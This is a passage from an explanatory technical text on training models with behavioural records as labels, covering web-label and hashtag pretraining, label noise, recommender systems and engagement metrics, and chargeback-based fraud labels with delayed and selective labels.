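Google had a larger collection, JFT-300M, with 300 million images and 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) report that an algorithm assigned the labels from a mixture of raw web signals, links between web pages and user feedback. It started with more than a billion image-label pairs and kept those it rated most reliable. JFT-300M is only partly a case of learning from user behaviour, and the paper does not report how much each source contributed.

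About 20% of the remaining labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues could not estimate how many correct labels were missing, because nobody had listed everything in the pictures. During training, a missing label counted as a sign that the object was absent, unless a hierarchy of categories supplied the label. For example, a picture labelled "apple" was also labelled "fruit".

The researchers used these labels for pretraining, in which a network learns from a large general data set before training on a smaller one for a particular task. One pretraining pass took two months on 50 graphics processors. The table compares the results with those of the same type of network trained without JFT-300M. The ImageNet row gives the percentage of test photographs that the network identified correctly on its first guess, and the other rows give each task's standard score out of 100.

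| Task | Without JFT-300M | With JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object (ImageNet) | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| Finding objects and drawing boxes around them | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Assigning each pixel to an object | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Locating people's joints | 62.4 | 64.8 |

To see how the gains depended on quantity, Sun and colleagues also pretrained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Scores for finding objects and for labelling pixels grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. At that rate, going from 100 to 300 million images adds about as many points as going from 10 to 30 million, although it takes ten times as many new images. The number of categories mattered less. With 30 million images, a network trained on all the categories scored 31.9 at finding objects, and one trained on 941 of them scored 31.2.

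### Instagram hashtags

A hashtag is a label that people attach to their own pictures so that others can find them. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) trained networks at Facebook to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. In the earlier triple, the picture is the situation x and the person's choice of hashtags is the action a, but the training used no consequence r.

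The researchers first chose a list of hashtags and downloaded images that had at least one of them. They then merged synonyms using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so that #brownbear and #ursusarctos became one label. Their shortest list had about 1,500 hashtags, all synonyms for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The longest had about 17,000 and drew on all of WordNet's nouns. Because some hashtags are far more common than others, the researchers showed the network images with rare hashtags more often than such images occur on Instagram, which improved later ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

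The network gave every hashtag on the list a probability, and these added up to 1. A picture with k hashtags had a target of 1/k for each of them and zero for the rest. After this pretraining, the researchers replaced the network's last layer with one for ImageNet's classes and trained the network further on ImageNet.

The best network had 829 million parameters and trained on 940 million images with the shorter hashtag list. It reached 85.4% on ImageNet, the highest published result of its kind at the time, while training the same models on ImageNet alone gave 79.8%. Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, though the gains shrank between one billion and 3.5 billion images. The shorter hashtag list worked better for ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, but the longer list was about 7 points ahead on a version with 9,000 classes.

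Hashtags name what is in a picture but not where in the picture it appears. On a test of locating people's joints, a network pretrained on hashtags scored 65.3%, against 67.0% for one pretrained on ImageNet. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that hashtag training may improve a network's recognition of things while weakening its ability to locate them. That would matter for a machine that has to avoid people as well as recognise them. JFT-300M's labels do not give locations either, yet pretraining on them improved results on the same kind of test, so the weakness may not apply to all web labels.

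### Random and systematic errors

Mahajan and colleagues could not count the wrong hashtags in their data, so they tested the effect of such errors by adding more. They replaced a share of the hashtags on a billion images with others drawn at random, in proportion to how common each one was. Replacing 10% lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two.

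Random errors in hashtags do little damage, but errors that consistently use the same wrong label can do more, even when there are fewer of them. Suppose people post 1,000 photographs of tortoises with one hashtag each, and 100 of the photographs show hatchlings. In the first case, 40% of all the hashtags are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over 100 other hashtags. In the second, everyone tags adult tortoises correctly, but most people tag hatchlings as turtles.

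| Kind of error | Wrong hashtags among all 1,000 | Hashtags on the 100 hatchlings | What a network learns to call a hatchling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 400 | 60 #tortoise, 40 spread over 100 others | tortoise |
| Shared habit | 80 | 20 #tortoise, 80 #turtle | turtle |

Training pushes the probability the network gives each hashtag towards that hashtag's share among pictures that look alike to it. With random errors, #tortoise has a 60% share among hatchlings and each wrong hashtag averages 0.4%, so the network ranks #tortoise first by a wide margin. With the shared habit, #turtle has 80% and #tortoise 20%, so the network ranks #turtle first even though 92% of all the hashtags are correct.

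A larger sample helps only in the first case. Chance would typically move the share of #tortoise about 5 percentage points away from 60% with 100 hatchlings, but only about 0.15 points with 100,000. In the second case, a larger sample makes the network's estimate of the habit more precise, so it labels hatchlings as turtles with more confidence.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Since a random label is sometimes right by luck, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A network trained on this mixture still recognised 91% of new digits. The researchers explain that the wrong labels pull the parameters in different directions and roughly cancel out. Training with more random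 labels did require more correct ones. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed high as long as the right label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one, and fell when the most common wrong label was about as frequent. These errors could depend on which digit a picture showed but not on the individual picture, so the experiment did not cover a case like the hatchlings. The proof in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) does not cover it either, because it assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. The paper leaves errors that depend on the class or the picture to later work. Earlier controlled experiments had used only artificial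 errors, so *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) introduced a benchmark with controlled amounts of real labelling errors from the web.

The test with corrupted hashtags has the same limit. It replaced hashtags with ones unrelated to the pictures, but the mistakes that people and labelling programs make are often related to them. Labels in JFT-300M confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses, presumably because the same word appeared near both. Microsoft's *clickture data summary* (2014) describes a dataset for training dog recognisers. The first filter used to build it kept queries containing "dog" or "puppy", which would also include queries about hot dogs.

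Some attempts to clean labels remove random errors and spread systematic ones. Hua and colleagues let each image in Clickture borrow labels from images that looked similar. The weight of a label t was

w(t) = Σ Cᵢ(t) × exp(−αdᵢ),

where Cᵢ(t) is the number of clicks that similar image i received for the query t, dᵢ is its visual distance from the first image, and α sets how quickly its influence fades. A stray click on one image has little effect if its neighbours lack the same label. The method raised the share of relevant pictures in a search for similar images by more than 21 percentage points. However, one picture of a shoe acquired the labels "music" and "notes", because several drawings of musical notes had nearly the same shape.

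Omissions can also be systematic. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022), a later study of hashtags, points out that people add them to make pictures searchable and leave out much of what the pictures contain. Suppose someone tags a photograph of a party #cake and #birthday, and the photograph also shows a frayed cable on the floor. Under the training rule above, #cable has a target of zero. Few people would tag the cable, so training on a billion more party photographs would teach the network to ignore it more reliably. An annotator asked to look for hazards could supply the missing label. By contrast, a network can learn to recognise a dangerous animal from hashtags, because people who photograph a bear usually want others to know it is a bear.

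### Captions and self-supervised training

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of image recognition from early networks that predicted the words of captions, through networks trained on hashtags, to ALIGN and CLIP, two 2021 systems that learned from whole captions. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), ALIGN used hundreds of millions of images with their alt-text, the description that a web page stores for people who cannot see the picture. On many tasks, it matched or beat networks pretrained on ImageNet's hand-made labels.

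The training method, contrastive learning, resembles DSSM's, with an image in place of the query and its caption in place of the clicked page title. The other captions in the batch serve as the wrong answers. The network can therefore learn from any phrase and needs no fixed list of classes. But people write alt-text for another purpose, so it reflects habits they share. Developers often use an existing network to filter out badly matched pairs. LAION-5B, a public set of 5.85 billion pairs, used CLIP for this. Such a filter will tend to keep errors that the filtering network has also learned.

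Self-supervised training uses no words. In masked autoencoding, the training program hides most of an image and the network learns to fill in the missing part. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, uses another method, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that DINOv3's main training set was 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, the same source as the hashtag study but without the hashtags. Siméoni and colleagues also mixed in a small amount of ImageNet. They report that DINOv3 performs about as well as CLIP's successors at recognising whole images, and better on tasks that require detail at each point of the picture.

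Captions remain the main source of training data for models that connect pictures with language. Siméoni and colleagues report that two leading models of 2025, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. *TIPSv2* (2026) combines contrastive and self-supervised training on a much smaller set of 116 million images filtered from a web crawl. *More Than Seeing* (2026) trains a single model on ordinary text, image-text pairs and web documents in which pictures and text alternate. Some captions are now machine-generated, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that pretraining on regenerated captions worked slightly better than on the original alt-text.

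Hashtags are still used as labels. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that trains on billions of Facebook and Instagram posts in three stages: masked autoencoding, then predicting hashtags, then matching captions. Its image-only version reached 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet. A smaller version reached 87.1% after the hashtag stage and 87.3% after the caption stage.

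The researchers also tried replacing users' video captions with machine-written ones. This made it easier to find the right text for a video, but accuracy at recognising human actions fell by 4%. They attribute the drop to the loss of hashtags, which often name an action that the generated caption leaves out, and they recovered the accuracy by training on both kinds of caption.

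## Viewing and ad logs in recommendation networks

A recommendation network chooses a few videos, products or adverts for one person from a catalogue that may hold millions. It learns mainly from what that person and others chose before. Networks trained on hashtags had trouble with things that people left untagged. Viewing logs have the same problem on a much larger scale, because almost every viewer has watched only a tiny fraction of the videos.

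### Positive-only records

*Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) describes such records as positive only, because they list just the items a person selected. The remaining items include some the person would dislike and some the recommender ought to show next. Training can't leave them out, because a network trained only on watched videos could fit the data perfectly by giving every video the top score.

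Hu and colleagues instead kept every unwatched show as a weak dislike, using the confidence value c from earlier to weight each error in the total that training minimises:

Σ cᵤᵢ (pᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)².

The sum runs over every pair of a user u and a show i. The preference p is 1 or 0, as before, while xᵤ and yᵢ are lists of numbers that describe the user and the show. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted preference. (The full formula has another term that discourages very large numbers.)

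Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for both a show the user watched twice and one the user never watched. Their confidences are 81 and 1, so the first error adds 81 × 0.25, or about 20, to the total, and the second adds 0.25. Training therefore does far more to correct the first error. The unwatched shows still matter because there are thousands of them, and together they pull down the scores of shows unlike anything the user has watched.

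Hu and colleagues tested the model on shows that people watched for the first time in the week after the training data ended. These shows were on average 8.35% of the way down the model's ranked list. Ranking by popularity alone put them 16.46% of the way down, and a random order would have put them halfway.

Developers can also use a pairwise objective, which requires only that a selected item score above an unselected one, or a softmax objective like DSSM's. Rendle describes both. Either takes a lot of computation if training uses every unselected item, since a service with a million users and a million videos has a trillion user-video pairs. Hu and colleagues found an algebraic shortcut for their squared errors, but deep networks generally have none. Most developers therefore sample some unwatched videos at random for each watched one and treat them as negatives.

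How the program draws videos to use as wrong answers affects what the network learns. Uniform draws from a worldwide catalogue mostly produce videos that are easy to reject, such as ones in a language the person doesn't speak. Drawing popular videos more often gives harder comparisons, but those videos then appear as wrong answers too often, and the network scores them too low. The program can correct for this by giving a video drawn ten times as often a tenth of the weight. This makes the sample represent the whole catalogue, but it adds no information about whether the person had seen any of those videos and turned them down.

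### YouTube's 2016 network

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe the billion-parameter system mentioned earlier. The first of its two networks cut millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, and the second ranked them for display.

YouTube had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and ran surveys, but the engineers trained the first network on watches, counting a completed video as a positive example, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing history than ratings. This mattered most for obscure videos, which hardly anyone had rated. For each watched video, the program sampled several thousand negative examples and corrected for the sampling, which made training more than 100 times faster than comparing the video with the whole catalogue.

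Someone who has just searched for "taylor swift" will probably watch a video from the search results next. A network given that search as input can therefore predict the next watch by reproducing the results page, which makes a poor homepage. The engineers removed the order of past searches, so the network could not identify the most recent one. They also took the same number of examples from each user to stop a small group of heavy viewers from dominating the training.

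The second network learned from impressions, the occasions when YouTube showed someone a video. An unclicked impression is better evidence of a lack of interest than an unwatched video drawn at random, because the person had a chance to click. Ranking by the probability of a click often promotes clickbait, which people open and soon abandon, so the engineers wanted to rank by expected watch time per impression instead.

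They did this by changing the weights in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. A clicked impression got a weight equal to the time the person spent watching, and an unclicked impression got a weight of 1. Consider N similar impressions, of which k led to clicks and watch times T₁ to Tₖ. The training program looks for the probability p that minimises

−(ΣTᵢ) log p − (N − k) log(1 − p).

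The minimum is where the odds, p / (1 − p), equal ΣTᵢ / (N − k). If P is the share of impressions that people click, and E[T] is the average watch time over all impressions, dividing the top and bottom by N gives

odds = E[T] / (1 − P).

When P is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. The table shows three invented videos, each with 1,000 impressions.

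| Video | Clicks | Average minutes after a click | Minutes per impression | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clickbait | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| B, ordinary | 50 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.211 |
| C, very popular | 500 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.000 |

Ranking by clicks would put A above B, although people spent four times as long watching B. The learned odds put B first and are close to the true minutes for both videos. For C, the odds are twice the true value because half of its impressions led to clicks, so P is not small. Among videos with high click rates, the method therefore still has some of the bias towards clicks that it was meant to remove.

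Covington and colleagues evaluated the second network by the share of watch time it mispredicted. They took pairs of impressions shown to the same user, one clicked and one not, and counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted if the unclicked video scored higher. A model with no hidden layers, which amounts to a weighted sum, mispredicted 41.6% of watch time, while a network with three hidden layers mispredicted 34.6%.

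Weighting by watch time corrects for clickbait, but it can favour less useful videos. A three-minute video that teaches someone to stop a leaking tap counts for less than a rambling one they abandon after twenty minutes, even if the longer video didn't help them fix the tap.

### HSTU and the move to very large models

For about a decade, large platforms relied on networks that combined user and item identifiers with many measurements designed by engineers, such as a person's past click rate on a topic. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's networks of this kind stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. The paper's proposed replacement, HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit), processes a person's history much as a language model processes a sentence.

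The history alternates between items and responses, for example video, like, video, skip. To rank a new video, the network adds it to the end of the sequence and predicts the response. To find candidates, it predicts the next item, but only items that the person responded to positively serve as labels. One pass through a long history produces many training examples, so training takes much less computation than it would if each impression were processed separately.

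HSTU is a variant of the transformer, the design behind large language models. When a transformer makes a prediction, it assigns weights to the earlier entries in a sequence, and these weights normally add up to 1. As a result, someone with two cooking videos in a history of four can look the same as someone with 200 in a history of 400. HSTU removes this constraint, so the second person's stronger interest can show. In a test on artificial data, this change raised the share of cases in which the right item was among the top ten from 6.2% to 8.9%.

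Long histories take a lot of computation to process, but people's behaviour is repetitive. Zhai and colleagues found that they could often train on a sample of someone's past actions with little loss of quality. In one setting, they usually cut a history of 4,096 entries to 776.

The largest models had 1.5 trillion parameters. In Meta's own A/B tests, the new ranking model raised the platform's main engagement measure by 12.4% and its main consumption measure by 4.4%. The paper does not name the actions behind these measures, so we know only that people did more of something the company counts.

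Another comparison shows how much the records of behaviour contributed. The old system's top 100 candidates included the right item 29.0% of the time. A version of the new system that used only descriptions of the content managed 11.6%, and the full version managed 36.9%. The full version's results also kept improving with scale. The researchers fitted the formula

hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 ln C,

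where C is the amount of computing used for training each day. Multiplying C by ten adds 0.0195 × 2.3, or about 4.5 percentage points. (The paper calls the relationship a power law, although this formula is logarithmic.) At the largest size tested, a year of training used nearly as much computing as the language model GPT-3.

### Meta's GEM

Meta applied a similar approach to adverts in its Generative Ads Model, or GEM, which it introduced in 2025. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the October 2026 version. Meta previously had separate prediction systems for different apps and advertising goals. GEM now learns from all these apps and goals together and predicts both clicks and conversions, which are purchases, app installations or other actions the advertiser wants.

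GEM is too slow and expensive to run whenever someone opens an app, so Meta uses it to train smaller models that choose the adverts. These models learn partly from what people did and partly through knowledge distillation, which means imitating GEM's predictions of what people would do. They also receive GEM's internal summaries of people's histories.

Li and colleagues credit GEM with 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click-through rate. These are Meta's own figures, and *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gives no baseline, period or test method for them.

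Most of the gains Meta reports for single quarters are smaller. Meta's *2026* (2026) attributes 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook and just over 1% more conversions on Instagram in late 2025 to a larger training run and a new design for learning from sequences. For the third quarter of 2026, AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* cites company figures of 1.7% more conversions in campaigns that send people to other sites and 9.6% more inside apps. Gains of this size could add up to the larger total over several quarters, but no one outside Meta can check this from the published figures.

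Conversion logs, like viewing logs, also don't record what people would have done if they hadn't been shown an item. Suppose 100 people see an advert for running shoes and ten buy a pair, but eight of them would have bought the shoes anyway. The advert caused two sales, but the log contains ten positive labels. A network trained on those labels may learn to find people who were already about to buy. To estimate the advert's effect, a company has to withhold it from a random group and compare purchase rates. Meta offers advertisers a feature that aims to produce these additional sales, and claims that its latest version produced 24% more of them than the standard model did.

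### How recommendations change the next log

A recommender's choices determine much of what people watch, and the resulting records become its next training set. Suppose videos A and B are equally good, and half of the people who start either one finish it. On the first day, ten people see each video, and by chance six finish A and four finish B. A recommender that ranks by the number of completed views then shows A to 90 of the next 100 people and B to ten. About 45 finish A and five finish B. The totals are now 51 and nine, so A looks much better than B, although the initial difference was due to chance.

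Propensity weighting could correct for the extra showings, but not if the recommender had dropped B altogether.

Covington and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training on all YouTube watches, including those of videos embedded on other websites. A video people discovered elsewhere could then enter the recommendations. They also gave the network the age of each training example. Without it, a model trained on several weeks of history predicts a video's average popularity over that period and misses a sudden rise.

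In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated a recommender that trained on choices it had influenced. The simulated users had known tastes, but they chose items partly because the recommender had suggested them. Over repeated rounds, users' behaviour became more alike without their getting more value from what they chose. The researchers could measure that value only because they had written the tastes into the simulation. A real platform would have only the choices, and its log might look like proof that people's tastes had converged.

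*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) demonstrated part of the loop on YouTube, using automated accounts that each watched many videos on one topic. That topic then took up a significantly larger share of the account's homepage. A person browsing that homepage would have had more chances to watch videos on the topic, and watching them would have added more positive examples of it to the log. The accounts had no tastes that could change, so the experiment does not establish whether real viewers become more interested in what they see more often.

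New items have no record to learn from. In March 2026 Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that traditional recommenders need a lot of engagement before they have a usable signal. Digiday's report of her remarks, *‘Not a big part of the work’*, adds that such systems can optimise only for what people have already responded to. Meta has since begun using language models to describe adverts by brand, colour, style and other attributes, so that it can apply the records of similar adverts to a new one. In AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*, a Meta vice-president says that this shortens the learning period but doesn't remove it.

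### What people watch and what they want

Even from a complete log with no feedback loop, we could not tell whether people want what they watch. The usual assumption, which economists call revealed preference, is that someone who picks one thing over another prefers it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examined what happens when this assumption fails. They model a platform that tries to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour.

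Each user in the model has two sets of preferences. One is impulsive and wants the next item now. The other is reflective and compares the item with other uses of the time. A simplified version shows the effect. After each video, the impulsive side carries the person on to the next with probability p, and otherwise the reflective side ends the session. The average session then lasts 1 / (1 − p) videos. If each video is worth v to the reflective side and takes up time worth w, the session has a net value of

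(v − w) / (1 − p).

The table uses invented numbers, with w = 2 throughout.

| Feed | p | v | Videos per session | Net value of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More absorbing, equally good | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Very hard to stop, slightly worse | 0.9 | 1.8 | 10 | −2 |

Both changes to the original feed increase engagement. The first doubles the value people get from a session, and the second makes them worse off than if they had never opened the app. A log of viewing time would favour the feed with the second change. That feed can later hurt the company, because a person whose reflective side learns to expect a loss may delete the app. Engagement can therefore rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the effect of more engagement depends on which qualities of the content the platform changes to get it.

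The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for evidence on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected tweets from two versions of each person's feed, one ranked by Twitter using predicted engagement and the other listing the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about the tweets, including whether they wanted to see such tweets.

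Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected angrier political tweets than a chronological feed did. Users judged that 62% of the political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. They found hostility towards the other political side in 46% of the engagement feed's political tweets and 38% of the chronological feed's. Users slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, but not its political tweets. The engagement signal was therefore a fair guide to what users said they wanted for much of the feed, but a poor guide for political tweets, which were the most likely to set users against each other.

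The researchers also reordered the tweets by what each person said they wanted. The resulting feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, because people tended to choose tweets from their own side. Stated preferences can also differ from what people enjoy. Someone may tell a researcher that they want serious news and then enjoy an evening of gossip without regret. The study covered one platform over a short period and asked about only a few tweets at a time, so it may have missed the effect of scrolling for a whole evening.

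Removing engagement ranking may not improve a feed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant change in political polarisation. Unlike Milli and colleagues, they changed the feeds people actually used, so their result is better evidence about the effects of switching feeds but weaker evidence about whether people liked what they saw.

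### Surveys and satisfaction models

Platforms say they no longer rely on clicks and watch time alone. YouTube's *Recommendations* lists satisfaction surveys among the information its system uses, along with viewing, likes and dislikes. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company says it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only four or five stars as time well spent. Few people fill in the survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

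The explicit labels this method adds can correct some errors in the log. For example, watch time counts a video watched to the end as a success, but a survey can record that the viewer regretted it. Meta's survey of Reels viewers, described earlier, shows how much may need correcting.

The predicted answers are less reliable than the real ones. Suppose 1,000 viewers watch a video, 20 answer the survey, and the model estimates the answers of the other 980 from their behaviour. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers behave alike, the model has little basis for distinguishing them. If people who answer surveys differ from those who don't in ways missing from the log, the predictions for everyone else will be biased, even with a larger model. YouTube tests its predictions against survey answers that it keeps out of training, but those answers also come from people who chose to respond.

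*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best public source of evidence on how such signals perform. The review, based on a workshop with people from industry and universities, found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using a platform. Adding survey answers and measures of quality could increase retention further, so a company may have a commercial reason to add them. Changes to ranking seldom had measurable effects on broader outcomes such as well-being or overall satisfaction, but the experiments may have been too small or too short to detect them. Much of the evidence came from the companies, which choose what to publish.

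Viewers can also correct a recommender directly. YouTube's *How YouTube recommendations work* says that the system uses dislikes and "Not interested" selections as well as viewing history. In one experiment with automated accounts, repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of homepage recommendations on the unwanted topic. But Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), which used data from more than 20,000 volunteers, found that the button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations.

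The automated accounts had watched mostly one topic and pressed the button repeatedly, while Mozilla followed people with varied histories and compared later recommendations with the videos they had rejected. The automated experiment shows that persistent use can work, but Mozilla's result is probably closer to what an ordinary viewer can expect. Many viewers never try this, and in a survey of 300 American adults that accompanied the automated experiment, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

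These signals let a recommender learn some safe behaviour. If viewers skip a frightening video within seconds, hide it or report regretting it, the network can learn to stop showing similar videos to people like them. As with search clicks, this works only if people recognise the harm. Viewers who believe a video promoting a false cancer cure may give it five stars, and a model trained on those ratings would then learn to recommend it.

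Harm may also appear long after the viewing. A viewing log would not show a child's lost sleep or poor concentration at school unless somebody measured it and connected it to what the child had watched. AdExchanger reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in a case several American states brought over the effects of social media on children, though a settlement does not prove that the recommendations caused harm.

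YouTube's treatment of misinformation relied on judgements from outside the audience. In a 2021 post, the company said that trained evaluators followed written guidelines to assess videos that came close to breaking its rules, and that it used their assessments to train systems that reduced recommendations of similar videos. YouTube says that changes it made in 2019 cut watch time from recommendations of such videos by 70% in the United States, among viewers who did not subscribe to the channels. This figure measures exposure, not changes in what people believed.

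## Payment and insurance records as labels for fraud, credit and medical need

Payment companies have a record of harm that video platforms lack. A cardholder can ask the bank to refund a purchase that a stranger made, and the complaint becomes part of the payment's record. Lenders record missed repayments, and health insurers record what each patient's care cost. Developers train networks on these records to decide which payments to block, who gets credit and which patients get extra help. These outcomes are closer to real harm than clicks are, but they can take months to appear, and an earlier decision may have prevented them from happening.

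### Chargebacks as fraud labels

A chargeback occurs when a cardholder disputes a payment and their bank reverses it. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) lists chargebacks among the most common fraud labels in online shopping. In the earlier triple, the payment's details are the situation x, approving it is the action a, and whether a chargeback follows is the consequence r. The simplest rule labels a payment fraudulent if a chargeback follows and legitimate otherwise.

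The fraud label comes late because the cardholder must first notice the theft and report it, and then the bank must act. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number on 1 March, the owner spots the purchase on 28 March, and the chargeback reaches the shop on 10 April. If a network were trained at the end of March, its training data would still label the purchase as an honest payment.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a real fraud-detection system took to block defrauded cards. It had blocked 1% of them an hour after the first theft and 30% after a day. Blocking most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), a bank usually has up-to-date labels every night, while other companies may get them later.

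Because of the delay, anyone training a model must choose between recent examples and correctly labelled ones. Suppose 100 payments each month are fraudulent and all of them eventually lead to chargebacks, with the hypothetical delays shown here.

| Time since the payments | Frauds with a chargeback so far | Frauds still labelled honest |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50 | 50 |
| 60 days | 80 | 20 |
| 90 days | 100 | 0 |

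A developer who trains on payments from 30 days ago has the wrong label for half the frauds. Waiting until the payments are 90 days old corrects the labels, but the training data then has no examples of any method that thieves adopted in the past three months.

If the delay is stable, the developer can correct the total by dividing by the share of chargebacks expected by then. If half normally arrive within 30 days, 50 chargebacks at that point become 50 / 0.5 = 100 frauds. Dividing clicks by the chance that a searcher saw the page works the same way. The correction fails when a new kind of fraud takes longer to notice. If thieves switch to small monthly subscriptions and only 20% of victims complain within 30 days, 100 frauds produce 20 chargebacks, and the estimate falls to 20 / 0.5 = 40 although the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

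*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes tests that are out of date from tests that are biased. A test on the labels received so far is merely out of date if neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the true answer. Otherwise, the test is biased. The paper also warns that common methods for detecting a change in the data may respond slowly to a new kind of fraud because they use only the cases with confirmed labels.

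Developers have found some ways to shorten the wait. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* describes a method that combines delayed chargebacks with the verdicts of investigators, who can check an alert soon after the system raises it. Later payments can also help reveal fraud. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, more than 90% of defrauded accounts had at least one more transaction within a day of the first theft. A purchase in one city may look ordinary until the same card is used in another city an hour later. This evidence comes too late to stop the first payment, but it can help the bank block the card before the thief uses it again.

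### Undisputed thefts and dishonest disputes

Some labels stay wrong even after a long wait. Investigators have time to check only a small number of alerts, so most other payments get a fraud label only if the customer complains. Some customers rarely read their statements, and a theft that nobody disputes stays in the log as a legitimate payment.

If thieves find that few people notice charges under $5, most of the small thefts in the log will be labelled as honest payments, and a network trained on it will learn to treat such payments as safe. More data of the same kind won't correct the error, as with the young tortoises that most people tagged as turtles.

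The opposite error comes from cardholders who dispute payments they made themselves. The research firm Datos Insights calls this first-party fraud and notes that people also call it friendly fraud. The network then gets a fraud label for the cardholder's own purchase, often made from the usual phone and for delivery to the usual address.

Estimates of how common friendly fraud is vary widely. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) gives a figure of 43.8% of all chargebacks, from a survey of more than 250 merchants by a company that sells help with disputes. Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number* credits the analysts Juniper Research with a figure of 22%. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. The card network Visa includes unintentional cases in its definition, though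 someone who forgets a purchase and disputes it in good faith isn't lying. Visa reports that 64% of merchants in a 2026 survey covering 37 countries had noticed an increase in friendly fraud.

Whether chargebacks are the wrong labels depends on what the network is for. A shop loses the money whether the card was stolen or the cardholder disputed a purchase they had made, so a network that predicts disputes may be what it needs. A bank looking for stolen cards needs to distinguish the two cases. If 30 of every 100 chargebacks are for purchases the cardholder made, a network that fits the records perfectly will flag some ordinary customers as thieves.

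### The payments that never went through

A declined payment can't lead to a chargeback, because there is no charge to reverse. Suppose a company receives 1,000 payments, declines 50 that look suspicious and approves the other 950. Five of the approved payments lead to chargebacks. For simplicity, assume that every theft among the approved payments leads to a chargeback and that every chargeback is honest.

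The log doesn't show how many of the 50 declined payments were fraudulent. If none were, the company turned away 50 honest customers, and if all were, it stopped 50 of 55 frauds. The true fraud rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.5%, and a longer log from the same system would not narrow that range.

In the selective labels problem, outcomes exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court can observe whether a defendant misses a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

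The company can get the missing information by approving a random sample of suspicious payments. Suppose it approves 10 of the 50 and four turn out to be fraudulent. That 40% rate suggests that 20 of the 50 are fraudulent.

| Original decision | Payments | Frauds known before the experiment | Estimated frauds after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 950 | 5 | 5 |
| Decline | 50 | unknown | 20 |
| All payments | 1,000 | at least 5 | 25 |

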